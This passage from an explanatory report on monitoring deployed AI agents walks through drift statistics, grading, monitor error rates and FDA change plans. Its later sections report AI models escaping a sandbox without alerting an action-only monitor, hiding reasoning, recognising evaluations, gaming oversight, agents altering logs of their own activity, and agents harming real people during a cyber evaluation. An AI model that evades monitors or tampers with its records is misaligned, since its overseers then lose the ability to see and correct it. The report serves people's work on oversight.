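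Finally, the plan has to name who acts. For the refund agent, this is the head of customer service, who is listed as its owner in the inventory. She needs a deadline and the authority to change the agent's permissions. Otherwise, people will look at the weekly figure and then forget it.

How often to measure was an open question at NIST's workshops, where one participant asked whether "continuous" really means continuous. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a sensible answer in an example from a clinic. Senior clinicians and safety teams review the figures on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly, and after an incident, a sudden change in performance or a software update. They look at how often the system raises alerts, how often doctors override it and how long they take to process its output. They then have to separate random variation from a real change, and consider causes outside the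 model, such as workload or poor training. At the bank, for example, wrongful refunds might jump because nobody loaded the new fee schedule.

### A drift statistic, worked through

Weekly grading works for refunds because a person can judge each one straight away. Nobody can judge the credit-scoring model's predictions that soon, because this week's borrowers have had no time to default. Banks therefore also watch for *drift*, a change over time in a system's inputs or in how those inputs relate to the correct outputs.

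A common statistic for the first kind of change is the population stability index, or PSI. The bank divides applicants into bands, for example by their risk score, and compares the share in each band now with the share at the baseline:

PSI = Σ(aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share expected in band i from the baseline, aᵢ is the actual share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the shares were 50%, 30% and 20% at launch and are now 40%, 30% and 30%.

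| Band | Expected (e) | Actual (a) | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium risk | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High risk | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.063** |

The two factors in each row always have the same sign, so no row is negative and changes in different bands cannot cancel out.

The threshold for a large PSI is a convention. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, describes 0.2 as the common industry threshold and uses 0.25 for credit. The bank's PSI of 0.063 is below both, so it would do nothing, even though the share of high-risk applicants has risen by half. If the shares moved further, to 30%, 30% and 40%, the PSI would be 0.24, which would raise an alarm at the 0.2 threshold but not at 0.25.

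The choice of baseline matters too. If the bank compares each quarter only with the one before, the move from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30 gives 0.063 and the next move, to 30/30/40, gives 0.058. Neither triggers an alert, though comparing the last quarter directly with the first gives 0.24. A fixed baseline catches such slow changes but will trigger alerts constantly after several years, so it makes sense to keep both baselines.

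Small samples cause false alarms as well. With ten bands and 100 applicants a week, chance alone produces a PSI of around 0.09. With very large samples, significance tests detect differences too small to matter. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every drift test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

More basically, the PSI does not measure accuracy. Suppose 2% of borrowers in the low-risk band used to default, as the model forecast, but the rate rises to 6% after a large local employer closes. If new applicants look the same on paper as before, the shares in each band stay at 50/30/20 and the PSI is zero, even though the default rate among the model's safest customers is now three times its forecast. Conversely, an advertising campaign might attract many more young applicants and push the PSI above 0.25, even though the model scores them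 well.

A high PSI is a reason to investigate, but a low one is only weak evidence that the model still works. To measure the model's accuracy, the bank needs some correct answers to compare with its predictions.

### When correct answers are late or missing

Machine-learning practitioners call the correct answer for a case its *label*. Solozobov reports that labels in fraud detection arrive 30 to 180 days after the decision. In consumer credit they take 12 to 36 months, and in money-laundering cases they can take years. Outcomes analysis, US bank regulators' term for comparing forecasts with results, therefore shows how a model performed some time ago.

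Some labels never become available. If the bank rejects an applicant, it will not learn whether they would have repaid. Refunds have no natural label.

Where people can judge a case, the bank can produce its own labels by having staff grade a random sample. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that occurs in 1% of cases, they need to grade 299 cases, because the chance of seeing none is 0.99 to the power of 299, or just under 0.05. If they find nothing wrong in those 299 cases, the bank can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

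That calculation assumes that graders recognise every failure. If they catch only 80% of them, the bank needs 373 cases instead of 299. It also assumes a random sample. Staff often grade conversations that ended in a complaint because those are interesting, but the error rate in those conversations is a poor estimate of the error rate across all refunds.

Measuring a failure rate takes more cases than spotting a failure. If 8 refunds in a sample of 400 are wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 4%. Rates for small groups of customers are even harder to measure. If 5% of customers write in Polish, the sample will contain about 20 of their refunds, and there is more than a one-in-three chance that none of those 20 will show a fault that affects one in twenty such refunds. The bank could grade extra Polish conversations and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

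Grading reduces customers' privacy because staff have to read their conversations. Participants in NIST's workshops also raised this concern. The software can remove names and account numbers first, but it has to leave in personal details that explain the request, such as a divorce that led a customer to ask for a refund.

When labels are late, *proxy measures* can give an earlier hint. For example, a rise in missed first payments usually comes well before a rise in defaults. For the refund agent, the bank could watch how many customers ask for a person, how many come back within a week and how much the agent pays out per conversation. Solozobov adds another proxy, disagreement between models. If two models that used to agree on most applicants begin to differ, at least one of them has probably got worse.

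Proxies take little effort to compute, and software can update them every hour. But each can change for harmless reasons or stay the same while accuracy falls. For example, more customers ask to speak to a person after a scandal in the news, even if the agent's performance hasn't changed.

### Detecting decline without labels

Solozobov tested how well a bank can tell whether a model still works by combining several proxies, without using labels. The data covered 1.37 million loans accepted from 2008 to 2018 on Lending Club, a US lending platform. Solozobov trained a simple model on the 2008 loans and ran it unchanged on the loans from each later year.

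Four monitors checked each year's results against fixed limits. Two were PSIs, one for the model's scores and one for its inputs, such as income and debt. The third measured how uncertain the model's predictions were, and the fourth measured how far its confidence had shifted since 2008. Each monitor that exceeded its limit added a weight to an overall alarm score between 0 and 1.

Solozobov ran the monitors on the real data and on three altered versions. The first had random noise in some of the inputs. The second had the same noise and changed the recorded outcomes of up to 20% of loans, so that some good borrowers counted as defaulters and vice versa. The third changed only the outcomes, for up to 25% of loans. This imitates applicants who look the same as before but behave differently, like the borrowers whose employer closed. The results for 2013 are typical.

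| Data for 2013 | PSI of scores | PSI of inputs | Indecision | Confidence shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for an alarm | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Real loans | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |
| Noise in the inputs | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| Noise and changed outcomes | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| Changed outcomes only | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |

Changing the outcomes made no difference to any monitor in any year. This was inevitable because the monitors don't use outcome data, and Solozobov presents it as a check on the software rather than a discovery. But the result is useful to show a manager who believes the model is accurate whenever all four monitors show green. A companion study of 590,540 online transactions found the same limitation in fraud detection.

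The monitors did respond to noise in the inputs. Across the years, the noise raised the PSI of the inputs by up to 1.84 and that of the scores by up to 0.92. Solozobov takes this as evidence that the raw figures can distinguish damage from natural change. That seems too optimistic for a bank, which would have no clean copy of the damaged data to compare it with. In 2013, the noise raised the PSI of the inputs from 1.890 to 1.944. Without the clean figure, nobody would conclude from 1.944 that something had broken. Two of the four monitors even moved in the reassuring direction.

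Two of the four monitors were over their limits in 2009, the first year after training, and all four were by 2012. From then on, the overall alarm score stayed at its maximum on the real data and could not rise if anything else went wrong. Solozobov describes the design as a stress test, since a real bank would retrain its model more often than once in eleven years. Lending Club's borrowers did change in that time, and the default rate rose from 13% in 2009 to 27% in 2017. But the study did not measure the model's accuracy, so the results do not show which alarms were justified.

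Solozobov recommends that organisations cover the blind spot with periodic audits on labelled cases, or by running a rival model alongside the main one. For the bank, label-free monitors are useful as an early warning during the months before loan outcomes are known, but they cannot replace a quarterly check of older loans whose outcomes are known.

### Why free text and long tasks are harder

A credit model produces one number per applicant, and the bank can group those numbers into bands. The refund agent produces text, so the bank first has to decide what to count. It could sort conversations by topic. If the shares for fees, card charges and everything else moved from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30, the PSI would again be 0.063. This would tell the bank that its customers' questions had changed, but nothing about the agent's answers.

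Suppose the bank raises a fee from €5 to €7, and the agent keeps quoting €5. Customers ask the same questions, and the answers have the same length, tone and apparent confidence. Every drift statistic computed from the conversations therefore stays flat, even though every answer about that fee is wrong. As in the loans with altered outcomes, the correct answer has changed without any change in the inputs.

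The monitors for indecision and confidence do not work well on language models either. In a credit model, they use the estimated chance of default, which is what the bank cares about. A language model's probabilities are for the next piece of text. It may split the probability between "refund" and "reimbursement" but give nearly all of it to a wrong amount.

Correct answers are also harder to define. A good reply about a fee can be worded in many ways, so software cannot grade it by matching it word for word with a stored answer. Replies to the same question also vary from day to day, so one graded reply is weak evidence about the next. One participant in NIST's workshops complained that people ignore uncertainty in monitoring results. That uncertainty matters more for these systems than for a credit model that always gives the same applicant the same score.

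Long tasks make all of this worse. Imagine that the bank has a second agent for disputed card charges, which reads statements, writes to merchants, compares their replies with the card rules and files a claim, in about 40 steps over several days. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, only 67% of disputes will contain no error. A dashboard that reports 99% accuracy per step would be truthful and very misleading. (Real errors are not independent. Agents often notice a mistake and repair it, and sometimes they build ten more steps on top of it.)

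Checking only the result can miss misconduct along the way. The customer may get the right sum back even though the agent opened accounts it had no reason to open. But reading every step takes much longer. Staff can grade 299 refunds in ten hours at two minutes each, while grading 299 disputes at one minute per step takes about 200 hours. Participants in NIST's workshops also singled out long agent tasks as a strain on resources.

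The bank can reduce the work by using ordinary software to check anything with a definite answer, such as whether the claim met the deadline and whether the money reached the right account. Staff can then read a few dozen disputes in full. That is too few to measure a 1% failure rate, but enough to learn the kinds of mistakes the agent makes.

### What graders, customers and field studies add

Many organisations now use a second language model as a *grader*. It reads each conversation along with the refund policy and judges whether the refund was correct. It can grade all 1,000 refunds a day, which staff cannot. (Models that watch agents for deliberate misconduct are a related but separate tool.)

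A grader makes mistakes too, and when failures are rare, its false alarms can outnumber the failures it catches. Suppose 20 of 1,000 refunds are wrong, and the grader flags 90% of the wrong ones and 3% of the correct ones. It would flag 18 wrong refunds and about 29 correct ones, giving a measured failure rate of 4.7%, more than double the true rate of 2%.

The bank can correct for this if it knows the grader's error rates, which it can estimate by having staff grade some of the same refunds:

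true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, this is (0.047 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or about 2%. But the correction only works while the grader's error rates stay the same. If its false alarm rate rises from 3% to 4%, perhaps because customers have started writing longer messages, the corrected figure rises to 3.1%, and the bank will look for a fault in the agent even though the agent has not changed. The bank should therefore keep comparing the grader's judgments with those of staff, say on 100 refunds a week, including plenty that the grader did not flag. A grader built on the same model as the agent may also misread the policy in the same way, and so miss the agent's mistakes.

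Rao and colleagues also left open how to combine human and automated checks. At present, the most practical arrangement seems to be to have people grade a fixed sample and use their grades to correct an automated grader that covers many more cases. The bank then gets a daily figure at a tolerable cost, and human judgment remains the standard of comparison.

Customers can report problems that staff and graders can't see, such as a correct explanation that was impossible to understand. But participants in NIST's workshops warned that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. This bias is severe for refunds, because customers who are wrongly refused will complain, but those who receive €40 by mistake will not. An agent that pays everyone would therefore look excellent if judged by customer feedback. The bank should use complaints to discover new kinds of failure, not to estimate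 how often the agent fails.

Field studies, in which researchers observe how people use a system in real life, fill some of the remaining gaps. The bank could phone 100 customers one week after their chats and ask whether the problem went away. It might learn that a third of them had called the branch afterwards, even though the agent's records counted all 100 conversations as resolved. People also adapt to a system over time. Once customers discover that the phrase "I was never told about this fee" tends to work, more of them will use it, and the baseline measured at launch will no longer reflect how customers behave.

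The drawback is that this can be slow. One workshop participant described waiting months for permission to run even studies that were exempt from full ethical review, and a vendor may have replaced the model by then. A quicker option is to send a small random share of conversations to staff instead of the agent. At 100 conversations a day and ten minutes each, this takes three people. The bank can then compare complaints and repeat contacts between the two groups every week. If both groups get worse, the cause is probably a new fee or a bad month for customers. If only the agent's group gets worse, the agent is the more likely cause.

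## Using AI models to watch AI agents

Grading a sample of refunds gives the bank a failure rate, but the sample will almost never include the one action in 100,000 that does serious harm, such as the dispute agent emailing a customer's bank statement to the wrong merchant. To catch such rare failures, the bank has to check every action. Suppose its agents together take a million actions a day, counting each lookup, message and payment. At 30 seconds each, checking them would take about 8,300 hours of work a day, which would require nearly 1,400 reviewers.

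Investigators may also need AI models to read agents' records after an incident. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If the transcripts averaged only a million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 36 working years to read them. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR had AI models do much of the reading and spent roughly $400,000 on them. The investigators were unsure how far they could trust the models' findings.

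Companies running agents increasingly use AI models to monitor them while they work. In January 2026, METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* described AI monitors as already in use at AI companies, third-party organisations and governments.

### What a monitoring model sees and returns

A monitoring model is usually a language model that reads another model's work. According to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, it may review the agent's actions (its tool calls and outputs), its *chain of thought* (the reasoning text that many models write as they work), or both. For the dispute agent, the monitor might receive the customer's complaint, the bank's rules, the agent's last ten steps and the email the agent is about to send. Its instructions would be to check whether the email breaks a rule or goes beyond the task.

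The monitor returns a verdict or a score. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes a design in which fixed rules settle the clear cases without a language model, and a model scores the risk of the others from 0 to 100. Actions that score above a threshold go to a person.

The bank also has to decide whether to hold each action until the monitor has scored it. Holding an email for a few seconds causes little delay and can prevent the harm. Holding every account lookup would slow down every conversation, so the bank might let lookups go ahead and have the monitor read them afterwards. It could hold outgoing emails that score above 30 until a person has read them, and automatically revoke the agent's access to email at a score of 90. These figures are arbitrary, and a score of 30 from one model need not mean the same as a 30 from another.

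### Ten harmful actions in a million

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of AI monitors, defines two error rates. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful cases that the monitor fails to flag, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Even when both rates are low, nearly all the alerts can be false if harmful cases are rare.

Suppose ten of the bank's million daily actions are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, so each day it raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Reading them at two minutes each takes 34 hours, so the bank needs six reviewers. Fewer than one alert in a hundred is true, and people are poor at spotting rare problems in a long queue, as the experiments on human review showed.

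The result depends mostly on how rare harm is. *StepShield* (2026) includes a similar calculation for a monitor that caught 95.4% of bad cases and wrongly flagged 5.6% of good ones. In the test set, 8.1% of cases were bad, and about 60% of the alerts were true. *StepShield* calls 8.1% a realistic rate, but a bank would switch off agents that misbehaved that often. At the bank's rate of ten harmful actions in a million, the same monitor would raise about 56,000 false alerts a day, and only one alert in 5,900 would be true.

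A second stage of review can greatly reduce the number of false alerts that reach staff. The bank could pass the 1,009 alerts to a slower, more expensive model that reads the whole case. Suppose this model confirms 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones. Staff would then receive 8 true alerts and 50 false ones, and at ten minutes each could review them all in under ten hours.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions caught, of 10 | False alerts for staff | Share of alerts that are true |
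|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 9.0 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Two stages | 8.1 | 50 | 14% |
| Two stages, but the second confirms 30% of false alerts | 8.1 | 300 | 2.6% |
| Two stages, with a looser first stage (catches 99%, wrongly flags 1%) | 8.9 | 500 | 1.8% |

The third row may be closer to what happens in practice. The only harmless actions the second model reviews are those the first has already flagged as suspicious, and if the two models are similar, they will tend to make the same mistakes. The second model also cannot catch anything the first missed.

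Loosening the first stage recovers some of the losses. Compared with the second row, the looser arrangement catches about 0.8 more harmful actions a day but sends staff 450 more false alerts. At two minutes per alert, each additional catch takes more than 18 hours of staff time. That much work would be worthwhile to stop a leak of bank statements but not a €40 refund, so it makes sense to set a separate threshold for each type of action.

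A language model isn't always the best choice for the first stage either. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) used a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks to compare ways to detect when an agent had failed but reported success. When each method could send 10% of cases to human reviewers, a simple statistical classifier found 72% of these false successes, while the best language-model judge found 13%. Half of the cases the classifier flagged were false alarms. Each method caught some failures the other missed, which is a reason to combine them.

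### How to test the monitor

The bank can measure false alarms by counting the alerts that staff dismiss. Misses are much harder to measure. In the example, the monitor misses one harmful action among the roughly one million actions it does not flag each day. Staff would have to read about three million unflagged actions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss.

So the bank has to plant known harmful cases, as it can to test its reviewers. As with graded refunds, 299 cases without a miss would indicate a miss rate below about 1%, but only for cases of that kind, and real harmful cases may not resemble the planted ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports in *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated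 them. With ten harmful actions a day, the monitor would miss one every seven weeks at the lower rate and more than two a day at the higher rate. According to AISI, showing that invented cases represent real use is an unsolved problem.

AISI used a monitor to find models that cheat in its evaluations. It adjusted the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against examples of cheating that staff had found by hand. It published the counts as lower bounds. A bank could report its counts to the board the same way, as "at least nine harmful actions" rather than "nine".

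### Whether agents are becoming harder to monitor

A monitor's error rates, which the calculations above treat as fixed, also depend on how much the agent's actions and reasoning reveal. AISI calls this *monitorability* and has spent much of 2026 studying whether it is lower in newer models.

*Loss of Oversight*, published in May by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, governments, NGOs and universities, as well as a literature review and the team's own analysis. It concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. But AISI's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems. Taylor (2026), in an informal post about the report, called current oversight "pretty decent".

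The experts were concerned that the techniques depend on features of current models that nobody guarantees. The main one is written reasoning, which the report describes as the most informative signal a monitor has. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a conference paper on measuring how well models can be monitored, found that monitors which read a model's reasoning did better than those which saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Watching actions alone still provides a minimum level of detection, because some harmful actions are obvious whatever the agent was thinking. The report calls methods that examine a model's internal computations promising, but not yet mature enough to make up for the loss of other signals.

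The experts disagreed about whether future models will reason inside their internal state instead of in text, which would remove the best signal for monitoring. They also disagreed about whether watching actions will be enough to prevent harm if developers add safeguards such as blocking or reversing suspicious steps. This evidence comes from interviews, so it can show what informed people worry about but not how fast anything is changing.

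AISI published measurements on 2 December. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than they expected. The figures below come from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

| What AISI tested | Earlier models | Recent models | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths problems solved without written working | Problems that take a strong student about 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra) | Maths only; the times are estimates |
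| Leaving specified content out of written reasoning when told to | Less able | More able, but rarely over tens of thousands of words | Models had explicit instructions |
| Leaving a simulated sandbox without an alert from a monitor that sees only actions | Under 15% of attempts | 45% (Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2) | Weakest sandbox; pre-release model with safeguards off |

The maths result matters because a monitor cannot read reasoning that the model never writes down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a different set of tasks and put the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range from eight minutes to an hour. The same researchers' earlier median forecast was that models might pass seven minutes by 2028, so even the low end of the new range is well ahead of that forecast. Most of the refund agent's decisions would take a person a minute or two, so the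 monitor may already have little reasoning to read.

The second row of the table shows a change from earlier work. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues found that models struggled to keep to restrictions on what they wrote in their reasoning while solving problems. AISI found that recent models do this better, but it tested only models that it had told to do so, and gave no figures on how often models do it in ordinary use.

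Researchers told the models to try to leave the sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what they can reach. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs and got out without an alert in 45% of the rest, or about 16% of all runs. DERWENT, AISI's name for a model from an unidentified developer, got out without an alert in 32% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. The monitor caught nearly all of the cases that needed the most complicated actions. These results are bad news for a deployer whose monitor sees only actions, though the bank's agents should have far fewer tools than the ones in the test.

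Developers have reported similar trends. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents had also tried to alter records of their own activity, although their written reasoning about this remained visible. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, a change the company says it did not intend.

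AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. It sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves.

### Tests that a model may recognise

In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

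This makes a good test result less informative. Suppose a model behaves well in all 100 runs of a safety test. If the test resembles real use, the tester can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves in less than about 3% of such cases. But if the model considered in 96 of those runs that it might be in a test, it gave no sign of suspicion in only four. From those four runs alone, the tester can be 95% confident only that the misbehaviour rate is below about 53%.

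OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra distinguishes *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, from *oversight gaming*, which is acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result was supposed to mean. A model can metagame often without gaming oversight, so the 96% figure doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in those runs. But a tester who sees only good behaviour cannot easily tell whether the model would have behaved well without that reasoning.

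An agent in real use might also suspect a test and behave well for that reason, but the bank should not rely on this lasting. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they had been told that a monitor was watching. The bank therefore cannot assume that a monitor's error rates in tests before launch will hold afterwards. The same applies to its error rates on planted cases if the agent can tell them from real ones.

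### What developers monitor in their own use

AI developers use agents heavily, and OpenAI has published the fullest account among the sources here of how it monitors its own. Its system has changed quickly. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that in March a model reviewed the coding agents' tool use and reasoning after each session ended and sent suspicious cases to people. Reviewing sessions afterwards can reveal a pattern of misconduct but cannot prevent an action.

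OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole *trajectories* (the full sequence of an agent's steps) before restoring limited access. A sequence can be harmful even if every step in it looks acceptable.

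OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four automated layers of monitoring followed by a human response. The lowest layer uses *activation probes*, which check the model's internal computations for warning signs. Above it are a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. This resembles the two-stage arrangement above. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the monitoring.

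In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) report that they spent three weeks testing the system as it stood on 21 July and found new vulnerabilities.

*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report of an incident in which the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. A faster monitor would have saved at most 15 minutes, which is another reason to let the person who reads the alert stop the agent immediately.

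AISI also had to improve its monitoring after agents in one of its cyber evaluations acted against real people, an incident it reported in August. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work.

A bank can copy only part of this. It can buy a monitoring model, review alerts in stages and plant test cases, but it cannot attach activation probes to a model on somebody else's servers. It may also receive only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none, which would leave its monitor with little more than the model's actions to check, as in AISI's sandbox test. The bank should ask the laboratory what reasoning the bank can see and what the laboratory monitors on its behalf.

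### How accurate a monitor has to be

Article 72 of the EU AI Act, the OCC's framework and NIST's AI 800-4 do not set a target error rate for the bank's monitoring.

More specific guidance may come from technical bodies. In October, AISI announced in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it would work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal standards. AISI does not want to mandate requirements, and its work is aimed at the laboratories rather than their customers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends developing standards to measure how well monitors can read a model's chain of thought, and considering the results in decisions about development and deployment.

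A single accuracy requirement for monitors would be hard to justify at present. If monitors had to catch 95% of harmful actions, deployers could easily meet the rule by choosing convenient test cases, since the monitor in AISI's study could have missed 0.2% or 23% depending on the test cases. A monitor could also meet the rule by flagging so many actions that nobody reads the alerts. It would be more useful to require deployers to disclose how they made their test cases, the miss rate for each type of harm, the number of alerts per day and the time from an alert to a stop.

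The bank can ask for the same figures when it buys a monitor. If a vendor advertises 99% detection but cannot say how many harmless actions its product flags per million, the bank cannot work out how many reviewers it will need.

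## Handling updates to models and systems

The 2% rate of wrongful refunds that the bank measured at launch applies only to the version of the refund agent running at the time, as does the miss rate of the monitor it bought. Unlike drift, which can happen while the system stays the same, an update happens at a definite moment. The bank can therefore test the new version before customers use it, if it knows that the update is coming.

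### How an approval lapses

The refund agent's behaviour depends on its model, instructions, tool descriptions, the refund policy and the fee schedule. The bank controls all of these except the model, and can require a test before anyone changes them.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. A program expecting only code could not ignore these marks as a person would. Those models are now obsolete, but the refund tool would have the same trouble if a new model put a polite sentence in front of each payment request.

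When a medical device is built on another developer's general-purpose model, that model can affect which requests the device refuses and how it formats its output, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Applied Clinical Trials (2026) adds that changes to the model may come from its developer rather than the device maker.

### The FDA's change plans for medical devices

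The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has some of the most detailed guidance on updates. The maker of an authorised medical device generally needs a new submission before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If the maker often retrains a model to improve it, this could mean a submission every few months. Since December 2022, a statute has let the FDA authorise planned changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the plan's three parts.

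The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes. The FDA recommends keeping the list to a few specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining on new data or adding compatible X-ray machines. The maker also states how often it expects to make updates, whether they will be automatic, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release it. The maker keeps test data away from the developers and sets the pass mark in advance. It compares each new version with both the original device and the previous version, so that a series of small declines cannot go unnoticed. If a version fails for reasons the maker cannot resolve, the maker records the failure and does not release the change.

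In the *impact assessment*, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that raises an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms, on condition that its sensitivity (the share of real events it detects) stays within a set margin of the original. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is two percentage points. If the new version detects 360 of 400 real events, its measured sensitivity is also 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 93%, so the maker has not ruled out a fall below 88%. Testing on 900 events with the same measured sensitivity would narrow the interval just enough to rule that out.

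The maker chooses these figures, and the FDA reviews them before authorising the plan. A bank that follows NIST's framework gets no such review. The FDA's guidance is not binding, but departing from an authorised plan can have legal consequences, including seizure of the device.

### What still needs a new submission

The plan covers a change only if the maker described it in advance and follows the protocol. The FDA illustrates this with several hypothetical devices.

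| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care alarm | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity inside the margin | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software | Two more smartphones with good enough cameras | A thermographic camera, or a version for patients |
| Ventilator advice | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the planned one |
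| Feeding tube checker | Better detection of misplaced tubes | Detection of collapsed lungs |

The ventilator example is the strictest, because the FDA had authorised the change itself and the maker departed only from the planned testing method. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission too. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) describes the same three parts and limits in the FDA's August 2025 version of the guidance.

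A change plan works best when the device's maker decides what will change. If the device runs on another company's language model, its maker can hardly describe the next model in specific terms, because that model may not exist yet.

### Evidence on devices in use

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that makers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will perform as clinical conditions change. The agency asked which measures people use after release, where they get the data, what prompts a closer look and how they respond when performance falls. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

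Public documents contain little evidence of such work. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined 692 devices authorised up to 2023. Only 9% of the approvals included a prospective study for monitoring the device after release. The true share could be higher, because some makers may monitor their devices without saying so in these documents. The FDA's 2024 guidance mentions strong interest in change plans but does not give the number of devices that have one. According to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), by December 2026 there were more than 1,600 authorised AI devices and no central way to track their performance, though the FDA had just awarded a contract to build one.

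In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI. On the paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency has some time, since no device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive.

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices covers several ways to handle changes, ranging from internal documentation to prior FDA authorisation and including change plans, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes retesting a modified device and comparing the results with those from before its release.

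The FDA also asks how device makers could detect and respond to updates to a model they do not control. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. Under another proposal, a model's developer could voluntarily file information about the model with the FDA, and device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Device makers would still have to show that their devices are safe and effective. The file would help only while the developer kept it current.

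According to Covington, another question is whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before release in return for thorough monitoring afterwards. This would make sense only if the monitoring took place, and the 9% figure gives reason to doubt that it would.

The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027. The FDA first proposed change plans for AI in April 2019 but did not finish its guidance on them until December 2024, so firm rules on generative devices may also take years.

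### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

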